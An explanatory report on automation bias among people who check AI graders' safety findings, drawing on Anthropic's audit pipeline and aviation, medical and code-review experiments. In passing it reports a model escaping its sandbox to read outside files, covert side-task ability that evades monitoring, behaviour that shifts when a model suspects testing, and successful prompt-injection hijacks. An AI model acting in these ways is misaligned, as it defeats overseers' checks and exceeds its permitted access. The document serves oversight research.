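# Automation bias among human reviewers of AI-generated safety findings

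## How AI-produced safety findings reach a human reviewer

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test how the model behaves, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack or lie to a user about work it hasn't done. One round of testing can produce tens of thousands of transcripts, each the full record of a model's messages, reasoning and tool calls in one test run. No team can read that much, so developers and outside evaluators have other AI models do most of the reading, and people check what those models report before anyone relies on it.

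Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount, or not look for, information that contradicts it. Much of the research comes from aviation and medicine, where pilots and doctors work with alarms, autopilots and diagnostic aids that are usually right. People who check AI-produced safety findings are in a similar position, and their review is only as useful as their ability to notice when the system is wrong.

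An AI grader is a model that reads another model's output or transcript and assigns a score or verdict. An auditing agent is a model that uses tools to probe another model over many steps and reports what it found. Both produce safety findings, which are claims about a model's safety-relevant behaviour or capability, including the claim that testing found nothing. The reviewer is the person who checks a finding before others rely on it, and the sign-off is the reviewer's recorded acceptance of the finding.

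### The path of one finding

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a long test report, called a system card, with each model release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, came out on 1 September. It reports that Mythos 5.1 does slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that goes against what developers and users want), but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This finding came from what the company calls its automated behavioural audit.

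The audit starts with scenarios that people write. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method as of April 2026, reports about 1,150 handwritten descriptions and 2,300 sessions for each model tested, or roughly two sessions per scenario. Anthropic has since added to the audit, so these second-hand figures show only its approximate scale.

An investigator model, an auditing agent in the sense above, then runs each session. It can set the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), play the user, make up the results of tool calls, and write the opening of the target's replies. It can also rewind a conversation and try another line, or start over. An AI system has therefore made many choices before any grading begins. If the investigator drops a line of questioning one turn too early, there will be no transcript of the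 bad behaviour for a reviewer to find.

A separate AI model, the judge, scores what the target did. It uses roughly 30 dimensions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic groups the September results under headings that include cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusal to cooperate, misleading users, concerning acts on the model's own initiative, cyberattacks outside the scope of the task, and character traits. Another group covers behaviour that bears on whether the assessment is reliable. If the judge scores every session on every dimension, 2,300 sessions yield about 69,000 scores for a single model.

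The 69,000 scores are too many to publish in readable form, so the September card summarises them at the top as "slight regression". That phrase covers mixed results. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, but it ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models had.

People or models can also introduce ordinary mistakes when they write up results. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a day later it removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone who approved the document missed the error, but the changelog doesn't include a cause, so this can't count as a case of automation bias.

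For the September assessment, experts read hundreds of transcripts, which Anthropic sampled "by a variety of means". The assessment also involved extensive model-assisted review and the generation of tens of thousands of evaluation transcripts. If the hundreds came from those tens of thousands, experts read about one in a hundred. The investigation took many person-days of expert time, but most of the transcripts will have had no human reader. The card also has a section for Claude's own review of the assessment, so a model helps check the conclusion as well as produce it.

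After a finding is published, other documents draw on it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Anthropic's routine of issuing risk reports every three to six months and standalone reports on model behaviour, in addition to system cards. Claim 3.4 of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment. A test result that reviewers accepted has thus become a premise in an argument about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, then relies on the August report for its overall judgement that the risk is low. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), presents the audit as a claim that the model has the best scores of any to date.

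The card for the 5.2 models, which came out in November 2026, presents alignment risk as a set of changes to the existing argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic concedes the new model's capabilities weaken Claim 3.4 but holds that its conclusions had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz likes the format and broadly accepts the conclusion for now. But he fears that people may keep relying on an argument after it stops being credible if each release brings only a marginal change and someone dismisses each change in turn. A reviewer who approves the latest change also, in effect, renews approval of all the premises beneath it, which they may never have checked.

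### Where a person can step in

People can intervene by choosing the scenarios, reading transcripts that the grader flagged, sampling transcripts that it didn't flag, checking a summary against its sources, or approving the conclusion. A phrase like "humans reviewed the results" could refer to any of these steps, even though they give people very different powers.

The choice of scenarios limits what the rest of the process can find, however closely the resulting transcripts are read. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has relatively thin coverage of scenarios with several agents and of very long tasks. It also reports that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught recent incidents, including one in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside. By the release of Opus 5.5 three weeks later, Anthropic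 had widened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing still has limits.

A test scenario also has to seem real to the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. There is some evidence that this suspicion affects behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* relays an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed that model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour on the audit then rose modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other evaluations changed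 little. A modest effect in one older model is limited evidence about other models. But where the effect exists, a finding can be too favourable even if the grader scores every transcript correctly, and a reviewer who sees only the scores cannot tell.

Reading flagged transcripts is the most natural form of review, because the queue is short and every item comes with a reason to look. The September card has a small example from outside the audit. Anthropic tested whether hostile instructions planted in web pages could hijack its models, making ten attempts in each of 110 environments. A program in each environment recorded whether the attack had worked. Of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, 29 succeeded. Staff then verified by hand that all the successful attacks in the evaluation were in low-severity scenarios. This kind of check can correct an overstated alarm,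 but it can't reveal a successful attack that the program recorded as a failure, because nobody opens that record.

Reviewers can find harmful transcripts that the grader missed only by sampling from those it didn't flag. This is tedious because they have to read many unremarkable transcripts in search of something that may not be there. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts selected "by a variety of means", but that phrase doesn't specify how many of them a grader had already passed as harmless. That number would be more useful than the total for judging how much the human review adds.

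A reviewer can easily catch a misattributed quotation in a summary by opening the transcript and checking which model wrote the line. Other errors are harder to catch because the summary agrees with the results table. For example, Gray Swan, a firm that tests whether Anthropic's models can be hijacked, found that it had mislabelled runs in earlier system cards. The runs were labelled "without thinking", but a change in a default setting had left the models' extended reasoning on. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to check how the runs were configured.

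A finding that nothing turned up is the hardest kind to approve, because it gives the reviewer no transcript to open and dispute, as a positive finding would. The reviewer has to judge what the search covered and what it would have missed. For example, Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring of the model in internal use found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a task), overtly malicious action or long-horizon strategic deception. But a reviewer has to weigh that result together with another statement in the same card, where Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

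### An invented batch of 1,000 transcripts

Real assessments rarely have a known right answer for every transcript, so this section uses an invented example that does. Later sections reuse its numbers. In the example, a test run produces 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a serious violation. An AI grader reads all 1,000 and flags 60.

| | Serious violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
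| Flagged by the grader | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader is right about 970 transcripts and wrong about 30, flagging 20 harmless ones and missing 10 that it should have flagged. If the reviewer receives only the 60 flagged transcripts and reads them perfectly, they will clear the 20 harmless ones and confirm the other 40. They can't correct the 10 misses, because they never see those transcripts.

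The grader's raw output gives a violation rate of 6%, while the true rate is 5%. Flawless review lowers the published figure to 4%. The review removes two thirds of the individual errors, but the published rate is still off by one percentage point, and it is now too low, which is falsely reassuring. This happens because the grader's false flags had partly offset its missed violations, and the reviewer could correct only the false flags.

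If the reviewer also reads 100 of the 940 unflagged transcripts, picked at random, they will find about one of the 10 missed violations on average, with a roughly 32% chance of finding none. Finding no violations in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that the grader missed nothing.

A commission error is accepting or acting on a wrong output of the system. In this batch, a reviewer would make one by opening one of the 20 harmless transcripts, seeing the flag and confirming a violation that isn't there. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the 10 violations among the 940 unflagged transcripts. If the reviewer never receives those 940, the workflow causes the omission, however sceptical the reviewer is. The omission reflects automation bias when the reviewer could look at the unflagged transcripts and doesn't, or opens one of the 10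 and overlooks the violation because the grader passed it. Training reviewers to be more sceptical might reduce the bias, but it would not prevent omissions caused by the workflow.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A third of the flags in this batch are false, so a reviewer who confirms them after a glance is complacent even when the glance gives the right answer. Deskilling, which happens more slowly, means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it. For example, a reviewer who spends a year on pre-sorted queues might then struggle to find violations in 1,000 unsorted items.

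A judgment is independent if its errors are neither caused by the output under review nor shared with it. A judgment can meet the first condition and still fail the second. A reviewer who reads the grader's explanation first may adopt its mistake, and hiding the explanation prevents that. But if the violation in one of the 10 missed transcripts is a few lines of code that look routine to almost anyone, a reviewer who has never seen the grader's verdict may miss it for the same reason the grader did.

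## Automation bias and its two kinds of error

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI grader shows automation bias only if the grader's verdict made the reviewer's judgment worse. The reviewer might have reached the same wrong answer alone, because the transcript was ambiguous or the violation was in code they couldn't follow.

### When reliance counts as bias

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes their definition, which says people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People take a mental shortcut (a heuristic) by looking at the alert or score instead of the evidence, so they make mistakes when the system does. The definition covers both commission and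 omission errors.

Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This probably overcounts, because some of the trainees would have misread the image without the AI. A stricter test is whether the person would have judged the same evidence better without the machine's output. Nobody can run this test on a single decision, so experimenters compare people who saw the output with people who didn't, or ask the same people to judge with and without it. Some of the most striking numbers in this field come from experiments that made neither comparison.

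The phrase "evidence at hand" also needs a limit. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that contrary evidence counts only if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise it as contrary and could reasonably obtain it. On this account, a reviewer who has one afternoon to approve 2,000 transcripts and misses a violation in one is not showing automation bias, because the workload is impossible.

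Anchoring, a closely related bias, is the pull of a first number or suggestion on later judgments, whatever the source. A reviewer who sees a severity score of 7 and settles on 6 might have done the same if a colleague had suggested the 7. Automation bias depends on the source being a machine, and Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that separates the two. Participants judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate, then received advice, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway. When advice to cooperate was labeled as coming from an AI, 44% did, whereas advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect. Anchoring alone can't explain why the label mattered. Most of the experiments described here used only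 machine advice, however, so their results can't distinguish automation bias from anchoring.

Confirmation bias is a preference for evidence that fits what a person already believes. A reviewer who is convinced that a model is safe may accept every "no violation" verdict and dispute every flag. Automation bias would make the same reviewer more likely to accept either verdict from the grader, even one that contradicts their own view.

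Relying on a good tool can also be justified. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology trainees, some changed their reading of a mammogram because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. They looked again and used the evidence better. About as many changed their reading because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When trainees changed only their stated confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason, which looks more like passive reassurance.

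### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error in a simulated cockpit. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

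Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Neither group got a prompt for these events and both had the same gauges, so the difference meets the strict test. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct information was on the same screen.

The unaided students received no instructions, so they offer no comparison for the commission errors. An earlier cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, provides a partial comparison. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist.

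The abstract of the 1999 article states that the unaided students performed better, but this depends on which events are counted. Over all 100 events in the NASA report, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided students to 83.68. The aid was right on 88. The aided students corrected between five and six of its 12 failures and got about five of the other 88 events wrong, so they scored almost the same as if they had always followed the aid. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found a similar pattern in an air traffic task. Compared with working manually, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

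In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today (2000). They had more reason to care than students pressing buttons for course credit, who might not have cared at all. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, and on a questionnaire afterwards the pilots answered that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. If safety reviewers are anything like these pilots, a reviewer's sincere statement that "the transcript supported the verdict" is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the transcript.

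In a follow-up experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directives had no significant effect. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the normal training to 2.59, but left omission errors unchanged.

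### Accepting a wrong verdict

In safety review, the most worrying commission error is accepting a wrong "no violation", because the case then usually gets no further review. Confirming a false flag is also a commission error, but it makes the model look worse than it is, which gives the developer a reason to investigate.

Medicine has the most evidence on people accepting wrong verdicts. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. They found that wrong advice from clinical decision support (software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment) led users into commission errors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they identified two influences, which were how the software presents its advice and how much effort users put into verifying it. They also proposed counting "negative consultations", which *Stuck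 on Suggestions* (2026) describes as cases in which a person judges correctly, sees wrong advice, and switches to the wrong answer. This comes close to the strict test, because the person's first judgment shows what they would have done without the machine.

Jovchevski and colleagues report two experiments that allow such a comparison. Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Of the 560 estimates with advice, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations. Time pressure didn't make these more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

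A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
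|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the left-hand column shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their unaided accuracy. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from good advice. If these readers had scored 60% unaided (an invented figure), the harm would account for about 40 of the 60 points. That would still be a huge effect, but these columns don't show its true size.

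A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable before seeing the AI's false alarms, but only 7 of 30 with the false alarms on screen. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

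Experience protected fully against false alarms in the aneurysm study but only partly in the mammography study. In aviation it may even have increased omission errors, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding that experienced pilots were more prone to them. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the fit between people and task also matters. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four didn't. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Safety specialists reading transcripts are more like the experts, so the figures for students and online workers may overstate the specialists' bias. The mammography result weakens this inference, because those radiologists showed bias on a task that was also familiar to them.

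### What a correction costs

Checking a grader's claim against a transcript is a bit like checking a number against the document it came from. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied number checking with 2,784 online workers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the values. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

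Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This group accepted more of the wrong values, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment for this effect of extra effort. But the group also changed fewer values that were already right, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics, accuracy didn't differ between the groups. So the extra work made people more likely to accept a value whether it was right or wrong, and with this mix of right and wrong values, the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out.

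The two kinds of error might not cancel out in safety review, since a missed violation can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look. A review tool that lets people accept a verdict with one click but asks for a written reason to overrule it makes overruling take more effort than accepting. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe this as an institutional problem, in which operators who must justify every departure from a system's recommendation may gradually stop challenging it, even when they have reasons to.

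Participants' attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Those with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Only 1,230 participants had completed the attitude survey, which took place a week before the task. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain the result. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may let more errors through when they evaluate automated systems. This is a reasonable worry about safety reviewers, but the experiment doesn't establish it because the participants were online workers.

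The type of error mattered more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented values, about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The study had no condition without AI suggestions, so the 31% could reflect automation bias, the difficulty of spotting these errors, or both. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor the quality of the AI's first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

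### Not looking where the system is silent

Whether a miss counts as a commission error or an omission error depends partly on what the screen shows. If the grader prints "no violation" beside each of those 10 transcripts and the reviewer approves the list, the reviewer has accepted 10 wrong outputs, which are commission errors. If the transcripts just lack a flag, the same 10 misses are omission errors. Even then, people can take the missing flag to mean that nothing is wrong. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* cites a study in which cancer specialists reading ambiguous mammograms took the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination.

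Software developers reviewing code are a closer comparison, because they too search a long text for problems that may be anywhere in it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 defects in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developers started from scratch. In another third, they started from a review written by ChatGPT, which they could edit, cut or add to. In the rest, they started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

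ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up identifying a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. The developers given ChatGPT's reviews kept most of its comments and reported more issues in total, but the additional issues were mostly minor, and they saved no time.

Judging by the developers' comments, individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in every condition. But taken together, the reviews from scratch covered 484 distinct lines, and those that began with ChatGPT's review covered 371. The developers with AI help had looked at the same places as one another, mostly those ChatGPT had pointed out. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased these developers and that they found hardly any planted defects beyond those it already contained.

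By the strict test, the developers found no less with the AI review than without it, though they may have lost the extra coverage that two separate searches should have given. If ChatGPT catches 42% of defects and a developer independently catches 50%, together they should catch about 71%, because the developer would miss only half of the 58% that ChatGPT misses. The observed figure was 50%. But if the developers would have found everything in ChatGPT's review anyway, 50% is the expected result even without bias. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, because both are likely to catch the obvious defects. The narrower spread of lines is better evidence that the AI review steered people, but it rests on only 24 reviews in each condition.

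This kind of steering would matter to a safety team even if each reviewer found as many violations as before, because two reviewers who both start from the grader's flags are likely to read the same passages and miss the same violation elsewhere.

### Whether deferring is a mistake

Experimenters can count errors without knowing why people make them, and researchers disagree about the cause. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two accounts, and call the patterns they describe weak and strong automation bias. On the first account, people save effort by using the system's output as a shortcut and never look at the contrary evidence. On the second, they trust the system more than it deserves and may follow it even after seeing that evidence. A reviewer shows weak automation bias by approving "no violation" without opening the transcript. A reviewer shows strong automation bias by opening it,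 noticing a suspicious tool call, and deciding that the grader must have been right to pass it.

Making reviewers open every transcript would address only the weak kind. There is little evidence on which kind is more common. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found little research on whether people who make commission errors give contrary evidence too little weight or fail to take it in at all.

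The strong kind is also open to the objection that people should defer to a system that is usually more accurate than they are. The grader in the invented batch grades 970 of 1,000 transcripts correctly. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would make the results worse by overruling it at every disagreement. Skitka's aided students did better overall than the unaided ones, despite their errors. On this view, some of what experimenters call bias is the result of a sensible policy.

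In the pathology experiment, the experts dropped their own estimate in favour of the AI's 67 times, which made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Anyone who takes advice will sometimes take bad advice, so the 38 cases can't by themselves prove that the experts trusted the AI too much. More of the changes hurt than helped, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues answer a version of the objection that says people who are unsure of their own judgment act rationally when they defer. They reply that warranted trust depends on what the system can do in the situation, and a person's lack of confidence doesn't change that. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people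 with such incomes, but defers anyway because the system has a good record. This does seem like a mistake, but the example works because the officer knows of a specific weakness. It is less helpful for a reviewer who has only a vague feeling that the grader has missed something. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify.

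The company has a reviewer because the grader is sometimes wrong. If it only wanted the most accurate single verdict, it could use the grader's and do without the reviewer. A reviewer who always agrees with the grader will be right on 970 transcripts but correct none of the 30 errors. Jovchevski and colleagues make a related moral argument that, in high-stakes decisions, a person must treat the system's output as open to challenge, and that "it has usually been reliable" is not a sufficient justification.

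If the reviewer who is right 90% of the time reads all 1,000 transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts, and their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, they will disagree with the grader on 124 transcripts on average. The grader is right on 97 of these, so letting the reviewer overrule it would add more errors than it removed. But the other 27 are among the grader's 30 errors, so someone who closely re-examines the 124 disputed transcripts can find nearly all the grader's mistakes without rereading the other 876. The less accurate reviewer is therefore still useful, provided that their mistakes differ from the grader's and that they record a disagreement even when they suspect the grader is right.

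## Complacency and the weakening of checks over time

Unlike the hypothetical reviewer who finds 27 of the grader's 30 errors, real reviewers probably read the thousandth transcript less carefully than the first. Their attention can lapse within an hour of reading. Over days or weeks, a run of the grader's correct verdicts can lead them to expect that a close look will seldom find an error. Over months, the amount of AI output can grow faster than the time people have to read it.

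Experiments give fairly good evidence that checking weakens within a session and that people miss more errors when errors are rare, though mostly in tasks that aren't much like transcript review. The evidence for a decline over months comes from the records of software teams, and growing workload explains that decline at least as well as growing trust does.

### Within a session

People who must look for rare signals, such as operators who oversee an industrial process or monitor a network for intruders, miss more of them as a long watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

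Most of this research may not apply to transcripts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays on the screen, and a reviewer whose mind has wandered can scroll back up, so the more likely problem is that a tired reviewer moves on too soon.

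Complacency can set in just as quickly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one.

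Tiredness alone doesn't explain this, because people caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and the routine's reliability then made no difference. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task, and people neglect the automated task because it seems to need the least attention. High reliability doesn't seem to be the whole cause, since some of the people with a steady routine had one that was unreliable throughout. Their attention may have drifted because the routine was predictable.

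On this account, a person whose only task is reading the queue should do better than one who is also drafting the system card and answering messages about the release. The comparison with the simulator is loose, because a malfunction there could occur while the person was looking elsewhere, whereas a transcript remains available until someone reads it. Competing work would probably harm transcript review mainly by reducing the time spent on it.

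### After a run of correct outputs

Suppose an AI grader is wrong in 0.5% of its findings and a reviewer checks 40 findings a day. On average, the reviewer then sees one error every five working days, with about 199 correct findings in between. More than a third of working weeks will contain no errors.

The reviewer's impression of the grader depends only on the errors they catch. If the grader makes one error a week on average, a reviewer who catches half of them sees one every two weeks, and one who catches a fifth sees one every five weeks. So the less closely people check, the more reliable the grader looks to them, which gives them a reason to check even less. This loop follows from the arithmetic, but how strongly real reviewers respond to it is an open question. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, but it can't answer this question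 because every radiologist saw them.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international skills test. The recruiters received their normal hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each was randomly assigned to receive either no recommendations or recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

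Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate judged applicants less accurately than recruiters given one that was 75% accurate. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to follow its recommendation automatically, and got better at working with it over time. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a person can either spend effort to check a case or simply follow the AI. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's advice leaves enough doubt. For a simplified version, suppose that a right answer is worth ten times the effort of a check to a reviewer, so checking is worthwhile when the risk of error is above 10%. If the grader is right 85% of the time, the reviewer checks everything, and every final verdict is correct because the model assumes that a check always gives the right answer.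 If the grader is right 95% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing, and 5% of the final verdicts are wrong even though the grader is better. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies from case to case, and the joint accuracy of person and AI first falls and then rises again as the AI improves.

The model also implies that people who underrate the AI make better decisions, because they check more and, in the model, checking never hurts. Beck and colleagues likewise found that workers with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate. But in practice, people sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with the higher-quality AI because they relied too much on their own judgment.

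The experiment isn't a reason for a safety team to choose a worse grader, because most transcripts never get a human reader and the grader's errors on those would stand. It also lasted only about an hour, and participants were told the AI's accuracy at the start, so it is better evidence about how people respond to a known accuracy than about trust that builds up over hundreds of findings. Still, it suggests that when a new version of a grader is more accurate, the team shouldn't assume its reviewers will keep checking as carefully.

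### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Even a reviewer who works just as hard may catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer. WBUR (2011) reports an example from the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory work. If 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain a weapon, a typical participant misses about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000, the participant misses eight or nine.

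People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, called performance on rare targets "disturbingly inaccurate". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect can be large even when targets are less rare than that. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the displays had one and 40% when a tenth did.

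People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the gap may be because players had less practice with the ultra-rare items. Similarly, a reviewer of AI transcripts might stay alert for false claims of finished work if they turn up every day, but miss an attempt to disable logging if such attempts turn up only twice a year.

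One explanation comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It distinguishes between sensitivity, how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, and criterion, how much evidence they need before they report a target. For a reviewer, the target is a finding that the grader got wrong.

The theory measures the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. Suppose an odd tool call appears in 30% of the transcripts that the grader wrongly passed and 3% of those it rightly passed. The likelihood ratio is 10, because the tool call is ten times as common when the finding is wrong. If *p* is the share of findings that are wrong, the odds that a given finding is wrong are *p*/(1−*p*) before the reviewer sees the evidence, and that number multiplied by the likelihood ratio afterward. If missing an error and challenging a correct finding are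 equally bad, the reviewer should call a finding wrong when the updated odds exceed 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1−*p*)/*p*.

This criterion is 1 when half the findings are wrong, so any evidence that points towards an error is enough to overturn a finding, but it rises to 99 when one in a hundred is wrong. At that error rate, the odd tool call leaves only a 9% chance that the finding is wrong, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let the finding stand.

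The consequences are severe. Take 1,000 findings, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer with fairly good sensitivity (formally, the evidence for right and wrong findings follows two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart). The theory gives these expected results:

| Cost of a missed error, compared with a needless challenge | Likelihood ratio required | Wrong findings caught, of 10 | Right findings challenged, of 990 |
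|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 99 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 20 times as high | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| 99 times as high | 1 | 8 | 157 |

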